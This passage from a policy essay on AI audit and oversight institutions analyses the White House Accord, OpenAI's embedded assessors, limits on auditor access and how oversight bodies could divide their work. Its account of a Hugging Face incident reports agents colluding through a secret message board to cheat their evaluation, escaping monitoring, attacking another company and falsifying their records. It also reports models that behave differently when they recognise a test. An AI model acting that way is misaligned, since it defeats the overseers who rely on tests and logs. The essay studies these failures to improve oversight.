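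Publishing the inspection reports would let journalists, investors and rival auditors look for mistakes. This would help more than adding a second overseer, who would also need oversight. Staffing the inspections would be difficult because most people who could inspect an AI audit have worked for an evaluator or a developer. A waiting period long enough to prevent a repeat of the KPMG scandal would keep many of them out.

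Some of this work could start without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality. Developers and auditors would have to open their files voluntarily, though a refusal would also be informative.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four-point plan, which is based on internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor risks, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of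 interest.

President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for three steps. In the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agree to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They will also adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review their compliance by the same date.

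A company that hires its own auditor makes the first two of the five decisions itself, and none of the commitments CNA reports restricts its power over the other three. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor is due a month before the standards for the controls it would presumably check. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor carefully, unless the company picks one it already works with.

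The board committee is more promising. If its independent directors chose the auditor, set the fee and were the only people who could dismiss it, the companies would have adopted one of the main reforms that followed Enron without waiting for Congress to require it. So far, they have promised only that the committee will review compliance.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. An evaluator who works at a company for months may learn things the company would not choose to show a one-day visitor, for example by hearing an engineer complain that nobody does a certain safety check any more.

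Ten days later, OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would open its models to scrutiny earlier in development, but that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Time to fix a security flaw is reasonable, because an early report could help attackers, but a delay is harder to justify if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

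On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment depends on further agreement |
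| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each person on the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check people who will handle its secrets. But it could also use a veto to keep out a tough critic, so it should at least have to explain any veto to somebody independent.

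Money is less of a problem than in Gujarat, but an evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR does not accept payment for its assessments either, but companies have given it access to and free use of their models, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without those companies' involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, and METR has assessed their models mostly in partnership with them.

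*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, says Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but an organisation whose main job is to help a company's engineers isn't auditing that company. The post also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

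OpenAI mostly controls the scope of the assessments. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR has proposed for such assessments. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in the agreements, because readers will learn some of what the assessor was unable to examine.

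thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. This is a surprising gap. OpenAI's September document, as Constantin describes it, asks assessors to check whether staff followed the conditions of a "safety case", the company's structured argument that it is managing a risk adequately. That is an auditor's basic job, and OpenAI left it out of the first round.

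Interviews are another weak point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a complaint about managers probably wouldn't want them to know about the meeting. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to stay anonymous. The company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

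### Redaction and repeat invitations

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

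The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records similar terms for earlier tests, in which evaluators could publish only after a company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Redaction is much less harmful when auditors have the right to disclose its effect. But they can't always describe the effect without revealing the redacted information, so readers may learn only that some evidence is missing.

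The ban on publishing results about internal models is worse. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public could read its whole report without learning whether that model deceives its testers. This matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. The committee could act on a bad finding, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

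OpenAI hardly needs a right to dismiss its assessors, because the first agreements are short and it can decline to renew them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. METR's second assessment also depends on OpenAI's agreement. Transluce and METR will therefore write their first reports while hoping to be invited back on better terms. Auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position each year, although their reward was money.

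The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism.

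OpenAI replies that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, as long as the company doesn't also present the attempt as the independent audit it promised the White House. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the accord.

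Some evidence suggests that evaluators who depend on companies for access can still publish alarming results. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development led to calls for new regulation. But the finding partly supported the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, who already wanted the industry to slow down. A report that a company had broken its own safety rules would be a better test of evaluators' independence.

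### The capture objection

Capture happens when people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve its interests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned about capture of AI assessment in a September 2026 paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The group also warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers can't easily meet them. OpenAI supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas.

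Companies may support audits because they think their own safety work is good, or because they prefer one national rule to many state rules, so their support does not make a law bad. Suspicion is more justified if they also help decide what counts as an audit. The center notes that industry proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks and so may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

Evaluators who work inside a company may be more prone to capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed the problems, and he concluded that its staff were too deferential to the banks. People who share an office with engineers for months tend to like them and accept their explanations, and may also want to work there one day. OpenAI's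 protocols cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods, but supervisors should also rotate the evaluators and have somebody outside the company review their conclusions.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the center's paper and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave unless other tools support them. This objection would apply even if every auditor were perfectly independent. The regulator in Gujarat could punish a factory for a bad reading, but under the White House Accord, a company that receives a damning report has to answer only to its own board.

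### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues say that people should urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. Each alternative has its own costs.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A central pool, from a levy on developers | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one client | Somebody must set fees and assign auditors, and companies will lobby whoever does |
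| The government | No developer can stop the payments | Budgets change with politics, and officials may want favourable results for national champions |
| Donors | An evaluator can start without a new law | Donors choose the priorities and may stop giving |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses a serious problem | They have little reason to study losses above the limit of their policies |
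| Investors or customers | They want the truth before they spend money | Others can benefit from the report without paying for it |

Credit ratings show how independence can fail when companies pay their own examiners. Investors used to pay the agencies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying for them. The agencies later gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 crisis.

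A central pool has the best evidence behind it and would not be expensive. An audit at the second of the four assurance levels would cost at least $1 million. If ten developers were each audited once a year, and a second auditor repeated two of the audits, the pool would need at least $12 million a year. Continuous monitoring would raise the cost to tens of millions, which the largest developers could easily afford.

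The main difficulty would be political. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to some kinds of bonds, so that issuers could no longer pick the most generous agency. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 but did not create the board, and issuers continued to choose and pay their own rating agencies.

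## What outside experts can see, and how quickly

Even auditors whom no developer chose or paid could see too little evidence, or see it too late. Each problem makes the other worse, because auditors who ask for more evidence take longer to review it, and the company keeps training new models while they work.

### What each kind of access reveals

An outsider who reads only what a company publishes learns what the company promises and how it describes its work. The outsider can spot contradictions in this material but cannot find out what the company omitted.

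Querying a model gives direct evidence of how it behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Auditors can put the same questions to any model, however it works inside, and repeat them easily. Querying also avoids some risks of deeper access, such as leaks.

In early 2024 outside evaluators often could only query a model and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so a rare failure may escape even a long search. When a query does produce a bad answer, the auditor still doesn't know what caused it, or whether the company's fix removed the cause.

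Auditors who can inspect a model's internals can use better methods, such as calculating which changes to an input are most likely to defeat its safeguards. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seemed to lack reappears. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, methods and the company's own test results, because these show where to look for problems. To limit leaks, auditors could work through a controlled interface or on secure computers at the company, without taking a copy of the model away.

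| Access | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company's promises and its own account of the risks | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Queries | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | Rare failures and hidden abilities |
| Internals | Some hidden abilities, and clues to why the model behaves as it does | How people use the model |
| Training records | What went into the model, and which other models exist | How the model behaves in use |
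| Interviews | What worries the staff, and where to look next | Anything staff don't know or won't say |
| Logs | What the system did | Activity that nobody recorded |

A few evaluators now have much more access than in 2024. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. From this evidence, which testing a public chatbot could not have provided, METR concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge.

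A later METR study shows how much an assessment's answer can depend on access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR could use data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration of the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed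 the company's own early-warning threshold.

Testing the released models would not have settled the question either. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. When unreleased models were included, Anthropic's capability scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

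Interviews were useful but easy to misread. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because a faster engineer does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

METR could not publish all the evidence it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

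His reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any study of how a company makes better models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a shallower review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Outsiders with deep access can reach better conclusions, but their readers may have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

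### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn after something goes wrong. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through one specified weakness. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July one of these agents started leaving messages in a shared store of software, where other agents found them. By 11 July hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test scored them. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

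Outside testers had little chance of foreseeing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that was never intended for release, so an institute that tests models before release would not have received it. OpenAI's own staff also missed the signs. The company's models had used a secret message board throughout May and June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two days after staff discovered an escape and cleaned up the affected system, the agents escaped again without anyone noticing.

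OpenAI published a statement about the incident on 21 July. On 29 July it agreed to let in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received the agents' posts from the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

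Most of those transcripts came late, and the delay shows why it matters who selects the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and looked in these transcripts for the agents that had written them, but most of the agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

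For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the writers of six more. Wherever two separate records of the same events exist, auditors could use the same check to see how much they were missing without having to trust the company's selection.

The investigators found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack, making the incident much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference in early August. The outside report added details of how the agents communicated, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

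It also showed how the agents had reasoned. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none had done so. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

The outside experts could not run the main model again to see whether it would behave the same way, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The seven questions they had agreed to answer did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but this was also out of scope.

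There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. They did not catch it lying, but METR admits that it might have misled them without their noticing.

OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say that nothing important is missing except where they note it. To its credit, METR also discloses that its staff worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions.

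The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement with OpenAI and just over six weeks after the attack ended. That is fast enough to inform a new law or a change in how companies test their agents, but much too slow to help stop an attack.

### When models recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described the results of querying a model as "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the model behaves differently with testers than with other users.

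Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 of them and never fails a safe model. Then 910 models pass, 10 of them dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches 90% of the other 50, or 45, so 955 models pass, of which 55, or about 6%, are dangerous. Passing still lowers the risk from the original 10%, but a tester who doesn't know that some models recognise the test would think the risk had fallen to about 1%.

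A bad result is still mostly informative, so the uncertainty mainly affects reassuring results, the ones companies most want to publish.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, or compare test results with what happens in public use. After reviewing Anthropic's case, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is sensible evidence, but it is available only after release and would not exist for an internal model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

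### How far AI moves between reports

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold over a one-year reporting cycle. If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when one report came out, they would be able to complete eight-hour tasks by the next.

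If an annual report stops accepting new evidence two months before publication, someone who reads it just before the next edition relies on evidence that is at least 14 months old. Over those 14 months, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have grown about elevenfold.

The table applies the same assumption to the actual intervals between reports.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length |
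|---|---|---|
| First full International AI Safety Report to the second | About 12 months | 8 times |
| First full International AI Safety Report to its first Key Update | About 8½ months | 4.4 times |
| First Key Update to the second | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| UN panel's preliminary report to its first comprehensive report, due in May 2027 | About 10 months | 5.7 times |
| UN panel's preliminary report to its first thematic brief | Under 3 months | 1.6 times |

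These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. Task length would grow sixteenfold in a year if it doubled every three months, but only about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven. Even at the slowest of these rates, a yearly report's account of what AI can do would be badly out of date before the next one appeared.

The measure also has serious limits. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50% success rate, but tasks of only 27 minutes with an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Changing the success rate therefore changed the estimate more than tenfold, which is more than a year's growth in the example. METR thought its upper estimate of over 20 hours was probably noise from limited data.

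By May 2026, METR considered time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Longer tasks take a lot of work to create, because somebody has to spend days doing each one to measure how long it takes. The best-known measure of AI's pace has therefore become least reliable for the most capable models.

Other measures have similar problems. METR warned that the index behind its estimate for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate real improvement. It put the overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. The dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also suggest that Anthropic finished training two more models during METR's 11 weeks there.

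Eightfold growth in task length does not mean eightfold growth in danger. A benchmark score in a yearly report may be useless within months, but the finding that companies choose which test results to share could stay true for years. Annual reports therefore suit facts that change slowly, and anyone who needs to know what the newest models can do needs a source that is updated more often.

### Faster ways to find out, and what they cost

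Short briefs are the easiest remedy. The UN panel published its brief on AI agents ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but the brief relied partly on METR's investigation. A brief based on other people's work has the same gaps as that work, and METR had not examined the effects of training, which were the panel's greatest worry. Other experts also have less time to find mistakes in a brief before it is published.

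Reviews after an incident can produce new evidence, and they would work better if companies and investigators agreed the terms in advance. OpenAI and METR settled theirs 16 days after the attack ended. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then the agents had enough control of OpenAI's systems that they could probably have altered the messages. METR thinks they probably didn't, but cannot rule it out. A standing agreement could require a company to copy its logs at once and to keep the model available for tests on a secure, isolated computer.

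Publishing faster would still make the findings less rigorous. If the investigators had published after their first visit, they would have missed most of the agents' activity and all of the falsified records. American air accident investigators deal with this by releasing basic facts first, usually within about 30 days, and their conclusions a year or more later. AI investigators could do the same if they label the early facts clearly and correct any errors. The company would have to let outsiders read sensitive records at short notice, which is easier if it has already screened those people.

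Automated monitoring could be faster still, because software can read logs as a system produces them, and it can read far more than people can. But METR's AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read some of the results properly.

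Companies don't always search the logs they have. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had reached the open internet without permission during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One case happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. An outside monitor might have looked sooner, but logs can contain customers' private conversations and trade secrets. Software inside the company could protect confidentiality by sending out only alerts, but outsiders would then have to trust that it was checking for the right things and that nobody had changed it.

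Duties to report incidents require the least outside access, because the company looks for incidents itself. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such a deadline would not have revealed an incident like Anthropic's before August, and it gives a company that would rather not know about incidents a reason to search less. Lawmakers could partly fix this by also requiring companies to search their logs regularly.

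Without such duties, the public may hear only about incidents that harm someone outside the company. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* makes this point about OpenAI, whose internal failures came to light because its agents attacked another company. Early beliefs about the size of that attack were wrong, and quick reports often will be too, so regulators should expect corrections and not punish honest ones. Companies would probably report more frankly if the first version went only to a regulator. But other developers could not learn from a secret report, so the regulator would need to publish at least a summary once the company had fixed the weakness.

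## How the work could be divided among the bodies

When an incident report arrives, someone has to check the facts, decide whether to order the company to do anything, and work out whom to warn. One office could do all of this, or a laboratory could check the facts, a ministry could give the orders and an international body could warn other countries. Dividing the work would give each body less power to abuse, but the report would have to pass through more organizations.

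### Eight functions, four institutions

In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed eight jobs that might need doing internationally, then described four institutions that could do them. Four of the jobs concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

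| Institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | The UN's climate and biodiversity panels | Little research to assess; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The international aviation and nuclear agencies | AI changes faster than standards; states may not join |
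| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Others could misuse what it shares |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research with a lot of computing power | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

Ho and colleagues say little about which functions should be kept separate. The combinations they mention are of compatible functions. For example, a Commission could do some of its own research, and a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway. But the problems they describe with each institution are also reasons to avoid some other combinations.

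A Commission needs "a clear buffer" between its experts and the policymakers who represent states. A Governance Organization would depend heavily on those policymakers, because states have to adopt its standards. If the two merged, the scientists would share a budget and leadership with people who might dislike their findings.

Sharing models can also conflict with policing them, because a Collaborative has to spread powerful AI widely to be useful, while a Governance Organization may have to restrict access to some of it. Ho and colleagues sensibly suggest offering access as a reward to countries that accept the rules. But if the same office distributed the models and judged compliance, a country that lost a ruling would also lose its models, so countries would lobby the inspectors to keep their access.

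The institutions also need different members. Ho and colleagues worry that wide political representation could stop a Commission from reaching a meaningful consensus. A Governance Organization needs to include the countries whose companies build frontier AI. If a risk were urgent, it might have to start with a small group, although such a group can find it hard to recruit other countries later.

### One large institution or several small ones?

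*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines how international institutions have fared in other fields. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. The World Trade Organization (WTO) dominates trade, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

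A central institution has more political power than several separate ones. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central institution, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this. AI bodies could easily conflict in a similar way, for instance if one told companies to publish the details of a security failure and another told them to keep the details secret.

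Centralisation also saves money, which matters most to poorer countries and charities. In 2026, a small country that wanted to follow AI safety needed people in Geneva in July and New York in September, and would still have missed the testing institutes' meeting in Seoul.

On the other hand, large institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. Once an institution exists, its members may struggle to reform it, and lobbyists need to win over only one body. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again. Several small bodies are less likely to all fail at once.

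Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter countries from joining and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since left the agreement twice.

Having several institutions lets countries pick the one that suits them, which can have good or bad results. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one body to another, and eventually to the WTO, over the objections of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines got a ban by leaving a slow forum and pursuing a new treaty. Separate bodies may or may not coordinate well without a central authority.

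Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central institution could be better than fragmentation, but a bad one could be worse because governments might be stuck with it. For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own.

By late 2026 the bodies' work showed conflict, coordination and gaps. A serious conflict arose when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, AISI, in the same month that the leaders' statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, called for evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. Coordination looked healthier. AISI lists a new agreement with Germany and a joint assessment, with its American counterpart, of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The gaps were the worst problem, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows.

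### Should the people who find the facts also enforce the rules?

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned only its own pilots.

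The American aviation regulator then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing anything, and now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

An engineer who has watched an AI agent escape its test environment is in a similar position to those pilots. She may talk much more frankly to someone who wants to understand what happened than to someone who could fine her employer. Separating assessment from enforcement can also help assessors get access to models. Britain's institute can't block a release, so a company has less to lose by showing it an unfinished model.

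Separation also gives politicians less reason to interfere. If testers stick to their results, a minister who dislikes one can't complain that they are making policy. The AI Security Institute's report on AI trends is "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The proposal for two scientific reports, one for experts and one for governments to negotiate, rests on similar reasoning.

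The main drawback of separation is that nobody may have to act on a finding. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't change the rules. In 1970 it began recommending automatic systems to stop trains before they collide. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

Separate bodies also duplicate work. An enforcer needs some specialists of its own to understand the assessors' findings, and specialists are already scarce. Both bodies may ask a company for the same records, and the company may give them different answers.

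Gaps are more dangerous than duplication because each body may assume that another is dealing with a problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a unit of the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. State regulators supervised AIG's ordinary insurance businesses, and the federal agency responsible for the whole group specialised in savings banks. The government had to rescue AIG when the losses came.

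Separating assessment from punishment helps more when the assessor relies on evidence that companies volunteer, because they could stop sharing it if the same body can also punish them. A company's goodwill matters less when the assessor has a legal right to the evidence, although employees may still choose what to mention. Private auditors and voluntary institutes therefore need the separation more than the European Union's AI Office, which can demand access to a model and then restrict that model.

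### A possible division of roles

One reasonable division follows. "In force" means that a body already does at least part of the job.

| Body | What it should monitor | Evidence | Output | Powers | Answers to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-led report | Research on frontier AI's abilities, risks and safeguards | Published studies | Yearly report, shorter updates | None | Its chair and writers; governments advise | In force |
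| Observatory | Incidents, major systems, investment, use | Company reports, news, public records | Running database | None, unless law requires reporting | Member governments and scientific bodies | Proposed; the OECD and others do parts |
| UN scientific panel | AI's effects and risks worldwide, except military ones | Published studies, company disclosures | Yearly report, short briefs | None | General Assembly for its mandate, but not its text | In force |
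| Private auditors | Whether a developer keeps its promises and meets standards | Confidential records, staff, models | Conclusion with an assurance level | Whatever a contract or law gives them | The developer's board and an overseer | In force as voluntary pilots; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Auditor oversight body | Auditors' skill and independence | Auditors' working papers | Licences, inspection reports | Suspend or disqualify auditors | Government | California has passed a law; proposed for the whole United States |
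| Government testing institute | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Its own tests, secret government knowledge | Test reports, private warnings | None in Britain or the United States | Ministers | In force |
| Regulator | Whether developers obey the law | Company documents, institutes' and auditors' findings | Orders and fines | Demand access, restrict a model | Government and courts | In force in the EU; the US has no equivalent |
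| International verification agency | Whether states keep an agreed limit | Chips, data centres, training records | Findings of compliance or breach | Inspect, if a treaty allows it | Member states | Proposed |
| Convening body | Whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold | Findings from the bodies above | A meeting of states at short notice | Call the meeting | Member states | Proposed |

Most of the existing bodies can't compel anyone to act. The power to do so lies mostly with the European Union, which can regulate only its own market, or with bodies that don't exist yet.

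### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

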